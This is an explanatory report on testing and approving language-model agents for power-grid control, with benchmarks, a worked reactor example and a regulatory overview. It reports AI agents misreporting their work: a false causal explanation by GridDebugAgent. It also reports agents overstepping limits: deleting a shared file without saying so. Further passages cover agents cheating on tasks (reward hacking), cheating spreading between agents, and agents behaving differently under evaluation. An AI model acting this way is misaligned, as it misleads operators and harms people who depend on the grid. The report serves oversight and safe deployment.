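Rojas and colleagues tested three language models from 2026 (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) without the solver, asking them for the full solution to 40 randomly altered versions of each of four standard networks. The average error in a line's power was 2 to 5 MW on the 14-bus network and 54 to 99 MW on the 118-bus network. With a solver, the error stayed below 0.003 MW. A small error was expected because the same solver supplied the reference answers, but it shows that the models passed on the solver's numbers accurately.

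The answers produced without a solver also broke the physical law that the power entering a bus must equal the power leaving it. If a generator adds 100 MW at a bus and customers there take 30 MW, the lines must carry away 70 MW. An answer in which they carry only 50 MW leaves 20 MW unaccounted for. On the 118-bus network, the models' answers had an average mismatch of 61 to 95 MW per bus.

A bad answer can even look better than a good one when judged on cost alone. In another of their tests, GPT-4o scheduled electric-car charging at a site with a 50-kilowatt limit. Working alone, it produced schedules that cost about $95 on average, compared with $101 for the solver's, because they left 7.5 times as much of the requested energy undelivered. They also exceeded the site's limit. When the model could call the solver, it matched the best possible schedule on all 20 days, but it took about 30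 seconds, while the solver alone took less than one.

### Three agents on simulated networks

Grid-Agent and GridDebugAgent try to repair networks whose voltages or power flows are outside their limits. GridMind (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) answers engineers' questions about a network but does not control it.

| | Grid-Agent | GridMind | GridDebugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Clear voltage violations and overloads, reconnect isolated buses | Find the cheapest generation plan, simulate outages | Diagnose and repair faulty networks |
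| Simulated networks | 15, 30 and 69 buses | 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses | 14, 30 and 57 buses |
| Cases | Seven scenarios | Standard versions of the four networks | 39 scenarios |
| Language models | Six from the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 families | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, o3, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| Comparison | The six models with one another | The six models with one another | GPT-4o with one attempt and no simulator |
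| Success rate | 100% for four models, 63% and 44% for two small ones | 100% for all six on the 118-bus network | 43.6%, against 7.7% for the comparison |

These language models are all old now. GPT-4o is the oldest, and OpenAI has since reached its GPT-6 series. A current model might do much better on the same scenarios, so 43.6% is a poor estimate of what agents can do today.

Grid-Agent's planner proposes a series of actions, such as opening a switch, using a battery or cutting demand. The software tries them on a copy of the network and checks whether they remove the violations without creating new ones. If the plan makes no improvement, the software restores the copy and the planner tries again. The hardest scenario had 29 violations at once.

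Success ranged from 44% to 100% across six models using the same agent design, so approval of such an agent covers only the model it was reviewed with. The weakest model, GPT-4.1-nano, almost never cut demand, which may explain some of its failures. Engineers would call a similar failure to act in a relay a lack of dependability.

The 100% scores are based on few cases. An agent that succeeds only 65% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of solving all seven independent scenarios. The developers also left a comparison with conventional optimisation software for future work, so the test doesn't show that a grid company would gain anything by using the agent. They recommend human oversight and a period in which the agent only gives advice before anyone connects it to a live grid.

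GridMind's perfect score mostly reflects its solver. The language model has to understand the request, call the right program and report the answer, and all six models managed this on the 118-bus network. The model has more freedom when it ranks lines by how critical they are. In one example, losing a single line pushes two others to 118% and 121% of their ratings and lowers the voltage at one bus to 92.8% of normal. The solver can confirm these figures, but the model has to judge whether this outage is worse than one that causes a single larger overload.

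GridDebugAgent had the most demanding test of the three. Rojas and colleagues ran 13 scenarios on each network. In four, the solver initially could not find a stable solution. The other nine covered voltage problems, overloads, equipment outages and one unmodified network, which may still violate strict limits. A repair counted as successful only if the solver found a solution with no violations left.

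| Network | Repaired by the agent | Repaired by GPT-4o alone | Violations before and after the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 8 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 48 → 8 |
| 30 buses | 6 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 128 → 67 |
| 57 buses | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 321 → 162 |

Performance fell as the networks grew. The agent made an average of 13 tool calls on the smallest network and 42.5 on the largest, where it often ran out of steps. The comparison favours the agent, because GPT-4o on its own had one attempt and could not simulate the result. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of the solver from the benefit of trying several times.

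The score also doesn't depend on how the agent made the repair. One of the agent's tools cuts demand, and a repair that disconnects customers counts the same as one that adjusts a generator's voltage.

The published example of a successful repair contains what looks like a false explanation. The agent disconnected a line, found two buses at 107% and 109% of normal voltage, and lowered the generators' voltage settings until both buses were within limits. It then reported that the outage had caused the high voltages. In another example in the same paper, a different agent examined the 14-bus network with no line disconnected and found the same two buses at exactly the same voltages. If both examples use that network, as the matching figures suggest, the high voltages were there before the outage. The report would have passed a check of its numbers and the voltage limits, because every number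 came from the solver and the repair worked. But an operator who believed the explanation might look for the cause in the wrong place.

### Benchmarks with independent scoring

Newer benchmarks allow a more direct comparison between agents. Trashchenkov's benchmark has 41 task families in eight areas, including protection and grid-code compliance. The agent carries out each task and a program checks the consequences, so a persuasive written answer can't raise the score. The strongest agents he tested scored close to the maximum on the benchmark's compact tier. They did about as well on unpublished tasks as on published ones, which makes memorised answers a less likely explanation. But the checking programs are simplified substitutes for full simulators, so an action that passes might fail in a more detailed study.

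*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) hides the scoring program from the agent and limits how many simulations it can run to validate its answers. In the pilot, agents must find pairs of outages that would overload a 39-bus network. The limit matters because the number of pairs grows much faster than the network. The standard 39-bus network has 46 lines and transformers, which make 1,035 pairs. The 30,014 circuits NERC counted in North America would make about 450 million.

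The pilot also uses a simplified calculation that treats every voltage as normal and ignores reactive power, so it cannot simulate a high-voltage cascade like Spain's.

Better data are hard to get because grid companies keep their operating records confidential. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore generate synthetic records in *PowerBench*. They try to preserve the links between different kinds of record, so that an agent has to combine evidence as an engineer would. However, synthetic records can contain only the kinds of problem their designers thought to include.

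### Getting the same task right every time

A grid company needs an agent to handle a routine task correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when scoring required correct answers across repeated tries and across the variants in a family. The same models could solve every family if they had several tries, so their failures came mostly from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

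An agent's inconsistency makes its faults harder to find. A relay with a wrong setting responds wrongly every time its input crosses that setting, so one well-chosen test reveals the mistake. Suppose an agent handles one routine alarm a day and gets it wrong 3% of the time, at random. It will make about 11 mistakes a year, but there is a 97% chance that a single test will miss the weakness and a 74% chance that ten tests will all miss it.

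These scores do not measure how often agents would fail at grid work. The researchers built the families from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, which makes the test harder than a random selection of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but a grid agent works mostly with numbers and text. The models also answered in a single step without tools. An agent with a solver could avoid some of these errors, but it might make others over a long task, where an early mistake affects every later step.

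### Doing the task its owner intended

An agent can also pass a check without doing what its owner wanted, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks. On average across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

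Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, the highest rate of the 20 models. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. On a grid, an agent told to clear every overload might cut off customers when it could have adjusted a generator, and GridDebugAgent's scoring rule would count that as a repair.

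Measured rates of cheating can be too low as well as imprecise. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses a language model to search its test records for such actions, and treats the results as minimums because the model may miss some.

Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

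This matters if several grid agents share a log of past actions. Relays can fail together because they have the same setting, but one relay never copies another's mistakes. If a check blocks an unsafe action but leaves it in the shared log, other agents might still imitate it.

Like the consistency scores, the cheating rates don't measure how often an agent would fail on grid tasks. Gray Swan's scenarios are general computer tasks, and the rates would probably change with different tools and instructions. An agent that can only suggest changes to one generator has fewer shortcuts available than one that can delete files, but it could still do serious damage through an unintentional mistake, which a cheating rate doesn't include.

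### What small simulated networks cannot show

The designers of a simulation choose which problems it contains, so rare combinations of conditions are likely to be missing. For example, a test network would reproduce the American data-centre disconnection of July 2024 only if someone had modelled both the timing of the voltage dips and the rule backup supplies use to count them. An agent could repair every overload in a set of 39 scenarios without facing a problem of this kind.

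Simulators also normally give the agent complete and accurate data, while real control rooms have to work with missing, late and wrong measurements. Xia found in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) that a check that relies on the same grid data as the agent can approve unsafe actions when those data are wrong, so the separate check offers less protection in a real control room than it seems to.

Power-flow solvers leave out most of what relays do. They calculate the grid's condition after it has settled, whereas a relay can act while the grid is still changing. Suppose an agent proposes to open one line and then close another. After both steps, a third line carries 90% of its rating, so the plan passes a check of its final state. Between the steps, however, the third line carries 160%. The basic North American rule bars its relay from tripping on load only up to 150% of the rating, so the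 relay may disconnect the line before the second step. Rojas and colleagues list real-time control and protection coordination among the problems their work leaves open.

A test that lasts minutes also can't show how an agent will behave over years of service. Owners will add lines and replace meters, and the supplier may update the language model. Grid-Agent's software saves successful repairs as examples for further training, which could make the agent behave differently from the version a reviewer approved. Operators may also check the agent's proposals less carefully after seeing hundreds of them, and none of these simulations included an operator.

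## How to judge a proposed agent, step by step

The eight steps in this section break the decision about whether a particular agent should act on a particular grid into questions a reviewer can check. Most of the steps are adapted from the way engineers approve existing controls. They are needed because good scores on simulated networks aren't enough to make that decision.

To illustrate the steps, this section uses a hypothetical agent that manages eight shunt reactors of 100 Mvar each on a 400-kilovolt network. Operators keep the network's voltage between 390 and 420 kilovolts. The agent reads voltages, forecasts and maintenance plans, then chooses which reactors to connect as voltage rises and which to disconnect as it falls. The numbers are illustrative.

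Switching one reactor changes the nearby voltage by roughly

ΔV = V × Q / S

where V is the normal voltage, Q is the reactor's size and S is the short-circuit power, a measure of how firmly the rest of the grid holds the voltage at that point. When S is 10,000 MVA, one reactor changes voltage by 400 × 100 / 10,000, or 4 kilovolts. At night, with fewer large generators running, S might fall to 5,000 MVA, and the same reactor would change voltage by 8 kilovolts.

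### Step 1: Name the function and who performs it now

Operators switch these reactors by hand, as they did in Spain in 2025. The agent would take over part of their work, so it should be compared with them rather than with a relay's speed and error rate. The company needs to know how often its operators connect a reactor too late, pick the wrong one or forget to reconnect one. It probably doesn't have these figures, because misoperation counts cover protection, not switching decisions. It can estimate them by replaying a year of voltage records. If it waits until the agent is running, it will have trouble telling whether the agent improved anything.

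The other comparison is between the agent and a fixed controller. CISA advises owners to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before pursuing a newer, more complex AI system. A simple controller could connect one reactor each time voltage stays above 412 kilovolts for ten seconds. In Spain, the first large trip came 57 seconds after voltage began its final rise. The controller could have connected five reactors in that time, while an agent that needed 20 seconds per decision could have connected two.

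The agent is therefore justified only if it can do something the controller can't. For example, the agent might predict in the morning that a planned line outage will raise voltage at 2 p.m., and keep the right reactors in reserve.

### Step 2: List the permitted actions and the worst single one

The agent needs two commands, one to connect a reactor and one to disconnect it. The worst command depends on how the software defines them. The table shows the result of a mistake when voltage is already 412 kilovolts:

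| Mistaken command | Voltage on a strong grid (10,000 MVA) | Voltage on a weak grid (5,000 MVA) |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one reactor | 416 kV | 420 kV |
| Disconnect all eight at once | 444 kV | 476 kV |

The simple formula is inaccurate for changes as large as those in the second row, but such changes are clearly dangerous because Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts. The tool should therefore accept only one reactor per command.

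Engineers can also put an interlock between the agent and the breakers, a small conventional program that measures voltage at the substation and rejects unsuitable commands. Suppose it allows reactor connections only above 408 kilovolts and disconnections only below 400. The worst permitted connection then lowers voltage from 408 to 400 on a weak grid, and the worst permitted disconnection raises it from 400 to 408, both of which are harmless. If the gap between the two thresholds were smaller than the effect of one reactor, the agent could repeatedly connect and disconnect the same reactor without breaking a rule.

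An interlock like this already contains most of the logic of a fixed controller. The agent decides only which reactor to switch and when, within the interlock's limits, so the company should judge the agent's benefits by those decisions.

The agent must also be unable to add to the list. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents be unable to change their own privileges, and that agents approved for low-risk tasks be unable to move to riskier ones by themselves. The reactor agent should have no access to the interlock's thresholds, line breakers or instructions for generators.

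### Step 3: Require the grid to survive inaction and mistakes

The approval rules for remedial action schemes (RAS) require planners to test what happens if a scheme fails to act and if it acts by mistake. The same tests suit the reactor agent, but a North American company would probably be adopting them voluntarily, because NERC's definition of a RAS excludes controllers that remotely switch shunt reactors for voltage regulation if people would otherwise switch them by hand.

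The first step is to check what happens if the agent stops acting. If voltage is rising by 4 kilovolts a minute and the agent freezes at 408 kilovolts, voltage passes 420 three minutes later. An operator could step in, but might not be watching after coming to rely on the agent. A fixed controller that starts connecting reactors at 415 kilovolts would cover this case. The agent could also freeze overnight with all eight reactors connected, just before morning demand pulls voltage down, so the fallback has to disconnect reactors as well.

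When planners assess mistaken actions, they should include the possibility that the interlock fails. If its voltage reading stuck at 398 kilovolts, for example, it would permit every disconnection. A RAS usually makes a mistake once, whereas an agent that has misread the situation may repeat it until someone stops the agent. If the agent can switch one reactor every two minutes and staff take ten minutes to notice, it can make five wrong disconnections, raising voltage by 20 kilovolts on the strong grid and 40 on the weak one.

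Allowing only one command every five minutes would cut this to two wrong disconnections, or 8 and 16 kilovolts, but would also make the agent useless against a rapid voltage rise. Engineers can instead allow fast connections and slow disconnections, because connecting a reactor is the safe direction when voltage is high.

### Step 4: Fix the version and treat every change as a changed setting

A relay's settings fit in a file that an engineer can compare with the approved design. An agent's equivalent includes its language model, written instructions, tool descriptions, data sources, any memory of earlier events and the amount of randomness in its output, all of which can change its decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so rewording the description of the disconnect command might make an agent use it more.

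The owner of a RAS may adjust a threshold without a new review. Changes to an agent shouldn't get the same exemption, because an engineer can calculate the effect of lowering a threshold but not of rewording an instruction. After any change, the company should rerun its recorded test cases and compare the agent's decisions with those of the approved version. It should also keep the approved version ready in case the new one behaves unexpectedly.

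Suppliers complicate this step because a RAS can go five years between evaluations, while companies that provide language models over the internet often retire a version sooner. A grid company could host the model itself or sign a contract that guarantees a period of service. CISA suggests asking suppliers whether their products work without a continuous internet connection, and requiring suppliers to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

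### Step 5: Keep relays and load shedding independent of the agent

If the agent fails, the faster automatic layers must still work. The agent should have no permission to change relay settings or block load shedding, and the relays should not depend on its computer, network or data. The fixed controller that serves as its fallback needs the same separation, including its own voltage measurement.

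An agent that only advises needs no route into the control network. CISA favours designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access to the network. An agent with authority to act needs a route in, which engineers can restrict to the two reactor commands.

The agent can still affect relays that are wired separately, because it can change the conditions they measure. Connecting six reactors by mistake on the strong grid would lower voltage by 24 kilovolts, or 6%. For the same power flow, the apparent impedance at a distance relay would fall by about 12%, which could cause the relay to trip a healthy but heavily loaded line. The simulations in step 3 should therefore include the relays.

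### Step 6: Look for common causes

If several control rooms use the same model, a bad update could introduce a flaw in all of them at once, and a failure at the supplier could stop every agent. Companies can reduce the risk from updates by updating one control room at a time. To prepare for a supplier failure, each control room needs enough trained staff to take over on the same day. CISA advises owners to keep an inventory of their AI components and of everything that relies on them. A system operator could request these inventories to find out which companies depend on the same model.

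The Australian Signals Directorate recommends adding a second agent to check the first. How much this helps depends on how often both agents make the same mistake. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of cases. If the agents share half of their errors, both are wrong in about 0.5% of cases, fifty times as often.

Separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, on a million test inputs. The programs failed together far more often than independent errors would explain. Two agents built on the same language model, or on models trained on much the same text, are unlikely to fail more independently than those programs did.

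### Step 7: Set logging, review, withdrawal and fallback

An engineer must be able to reconstruct a decision from the log months later. For each command, the log should record the voltages the agent read, how old those readings were, the agent's version, the command and the interlock's response. CISA wants the AI system to appear in logs under a separate identity from people and ordinary software. The agent should not be able to alter the log.

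Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, describe monitoring as a loop in which each warning signal triggers an action decided beforehand. Repeated warnings reduce the system's authority until a person has to approve each step. For the reactor agent, the loop could look like this:

| Signal | Automatic response | Who follows up |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock rejects one command | Agent continues, log keeps the details | An engineer, within a day |
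| Interlock rejects three commands in a week | Agent can only advise | The panel that approved it |
| Voltage data are more than ten seconds old | Interlock ignores the agent, fixed controller takes over | The shift manager |
| Agent switches a reactor during a disturbance | System saves all records | An engineer, with the same questions that RAS owners must answer |

Rejected commands are valuable evidence because they reveal mistakes before any harm occurs. Staff also need a way to withdraw the agent without relying on its cooperation, such as a physical switch that disables its command link.

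People can take over from the agent only if they can still do the job. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills. The company could have each shift switch the reactors by hand for a few days every month, which would also keep the human baseline from step 1 up to date.

### Step 8: Choose how much authority to give

The agent could have three levels of authority:

| Authority | What the agent does | Evidence to require first | Main weakness |
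|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommends a reactor, and the operator switches it | Replays of recorded days, compared with operators' own choices | False alarms take up operators' attention |
| Act on approval | Prepares a command, and the operator confirms it | Months of advice on live data, with counts of good, bad and late recommendations | Operators may approve without checking, or too late |
| Act within limits | Sends commands through the interlock | All of the above, the simulations from step 3 and a tested fallback | Mistakes take effect before anyone sees them |

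An agent's advice can cause problems too. CISA recommends comparing false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose dangerous voltage rises happen 12 times a year and the agent checks for one every minute. If 0.1% of its checks raise a false alarm, that makes about 526 false alarms a year. Even if the agent also catches all 12 real events, only about one alarm in 45 will be real, and operators will soon learn to ignore them.

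Approval is a useful safeguard only when the operator has the time and information to disagree. An operator has plenty of time to review a recommendation for the afternoon's reactor plan, but less than a minute during a voltage rise like the one in Spain. The Australian Signals Directorate says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

The three levels are a simplification. Dai and colleagues measure autonomy along six dimensions: what range of actions the agent can take, how much authority it has to commit to them, how fast it acts, how much power people have to override it, how much one action affects later choices, and how tight its limits are. An agent that can switch one reactor an hour without approval might deserve less concern than one that needs approval for every command but sends hundreds a day.

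The most defensible choice for the reactor agent is to start with advice and, if the advice proves good, move to approval for planned switching. The fixed controller should handle fast voltage rises because it is quicker and engineers can test it completely.

### How much testing would be enough

A developer may offer a long run of successful tests as evidence. If an agent fails each trial with probability p, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

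p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The last column of the table assumes that a situation difficult enough to count as a trial arises once a week:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate the trials can rule out, with 95% confidence | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Above 5% | 14 months |
| 300 | Above 1% | 6 years |
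| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 58 years |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | 577 years |

One failure in 60 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 5% to about 8%. A new version of the agent resets the trial count to zero, unless the company can show that the change did not affect the agent's decisions.

Even an error rate of 0.01% may be too high, since an agent that decides every minute would make about 53 mistakes a year.

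Simulation is faster than waiting, but it makes both assumptions behind the formula harder to meet. One is that the trials are independent. A developer might produce 30,000 cases by slightly varying 30 recorded days. If the agent's success depends mainly on the kind of day, the evidence is closer to that from 30 trials, which support only a 10% bound.

The trials must also represent the conditions the agent will face. If voltage never rose dangerously during a year of records, those records can't show how the agent would handle a dangerous rise. An agent that would fail every time could still score perfectly on all 525,600 minute-by-minute decisions, which would seem to support a bound of 0.0006% on its failure rate. Before the Iberian blackout, developers had no European case of such a rise to copy in their tests. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents may behave differently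 during evaluation, so even a realistic test could be misleading.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that aircraft and similar systems require. For example, if the target is one failure in a billion hours, a single copy of the software would take about 114,000 years to run that long. They also rejected the shortcut of combining several programs and multiplying their failure rates, because showing that the programs fail independently takes a similarly impractical amount of testing.

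Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a system has run for a year without failing, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of running another year without failing is only about even. They also found that other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and experience with similar systems, could not support claims of extreme reliability.

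The reactor agent doesn't need to be extremely reliable if the other layers limit the damage. Suppose a dangerous voltage rise happens once a year, and the agent fails in 5% of cases and the fixed controller in 1%. If their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 2,000 years, and 60 representative trials are enough to support the 5% figure for the agent. The calculation no longer holds if both read the same faulty voltage sensor, so adding a separate sensor would probably improve safety more than running another thousand simulations.

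### Testing the argument from precedent

The public has accepted machine autonomy on the grid only for particular tasks, so an agent's performance isn't all that matters. The zone 3 relays of 2003 followed their settings, but regulators still took decisions about overloads away from them because people had time to make those decisions. Similarly, the owner of a RAS with a perfect record can't give it a new function without another review.

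The other reading is that engineers accepted only narrow functions and checked each one beforehand. This matches the written rules better than the practice. Southern California Edison never submitted its separation scheme at San Onofre for review, and National Grid ESO relied heavily on Ørsted's own certification of Hornsea. This reading also doesn't rule out agents. An agent with two commands and an interlock has a narrow function that people can check in advance, but an agent with general permission to "manage voltage" does not.

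Dai and colleagues argue from theory that greater autonomy requires more structure, which they call the autonomy paradox. A language model's output can be plausible yet violate the physical limits that grid actions must respect at every step. Average performance is also a poor guide when rare failures cause most of the harm. Dai and colleagues propose that a learning system suggest actions and a conventional program certify each one against hard limits, as the interlock does for the reactors. As autonomy grows, engineers would spend less time calculating individual actions and more time writing the rules that automatic controllers must obey.

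Their article is conceptual and reports no tests on a grid. They also work in operations research, the field they propose as the remedy. They prefer generative models whose output follows exactly from a known starting point, because engineers can replay a decision, but they concede that this doesn't make a system safe. The 2003 blackout supports this point, because the relays that spread it were entirely predictable.

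One objection is that such a baseline is too strict, because people make many mistakes. NERC attributes 43% of misoperations to human performance, and Spain's reactors stayed disconnected while operators were deciding what to do. Refusing an agent that is better than the current arrangement does harm, even if that harm never appears in the agent's record. This is a good reason to measure the operators in step 1 and hold them and the agent to the same standard. However, the 43% figure supports the objection less than it seems to, because it mostly counts mistakes in designing, setting and maintaining protection, and is little guide to how well control-room staff switch reactors. Copies of one agent may also all make the same mistake at once, whereas operators in different control rooms tend to make different mistakes on different days.

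The opposite objection is that the baseline is too lenient, because relays are far simpler than agents. The industry tolerates a misoperation rate of 5.6% partly because each relay controls only a few breakers and engineers can work out why it tripped. An agent with the same error rate and a wider reach could do much more harm, and its mistakes would be harder to explain. An interlock partly addresses this objection, since reviewers can check it completely and worry less about the model. But it does not prevent mistakes within its limits, such as using up one area's reactors hours before they are needed there.

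The leniency objection matters more when an agent would act without approval. If the agent would only give advice, the strictness objection matters more, because an operator can reject a bad suggestion and the present arrangement is known to be slow.

### Uses without live authority

Many useful tasks involve no commands to the grid. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning as decision support that gives operators insights and recommendations in real time. The paper covers machine learning in general, not just agents built on language models.

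An agent could also look for wrong protection settings, the largest human cause of misoperations. Suppose a company has 10,000 settings, of which 100 are wrong. An agent finds 70 of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct settings. Engineers then have 565 reports to review, and about one in eight is a real error. That is a manageable amount of work to remove 70 hidden errors. The 30 errors the agent misses leave the company no worse off, as long as engineers keep making their own checks.

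The reactor agent could provide much of its benefit in the same way. It could run thousands of simulations offline to find the best thresholds and delays for the fixed controller, and engineers could verify these settings before loading them. The grid would respond faster to high voltage, and a technician could still use an artificial signal to test the device that switches the reactors.

### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

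CISA wrote its voluntary guidance with eight other agencies from seven countries. The agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions and urge limits on unsupervised control. They also tell owners to test an AI system on separate equipment before connecting it to a working plant, and to set performance thresholds below which control reverts to conventional automation. CISA notes that companies typically use language models in business networks and simpler predictive models closer to the equipment.

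The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would let an agent's independence grow in stages, but they want human approval before any high-impact action. They also acknowledge that current evaluation methods only partly capture real conditions. Under this guidance, the reactor agent could advise and, with care, act on approval. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Letting the reactor agent act within limits would be hard to reconcile with that advice unless the interlock made every permitted action demonstrably low-risk.

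The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it doesn't govern an agent used only on a British or American grid. According to the European Commission, the Act treats AI systems as high-risk if companies intend to use them as safety components in managing and operating the electricity supply. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines, calls this category narrow because a system must meet several conditions at once.

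It isn't clear whether the reactor agent would qualify. A recital to the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety, but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. An agent sold as a defence against dangerous voltage would be close to that description, but a supplier that sold it for routine voltage control could argue that it was part of normal operation. Reducing the agent's authority wouldn't settle the matter, because human involvement doesn't rule out a high-risk classification under the draft guidelines, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, which might cover an agent that compares relay settings with an approved list.

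The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, document how it works, make it log events automatically and design it so people can oversee it. The system must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack. A grid company using one would have to assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Much of this overlaps with steps 4 and 7, but the Act sets no numerical failure rate for a grid agent.

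These duties do not apply yet. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to another law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will apply to systems used in critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By that update, European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards that companies can use to show compliance. It covers the provider's quality management, so a company preparing a grid agent now has no finished European standard for the agent's accuracy or robustness.
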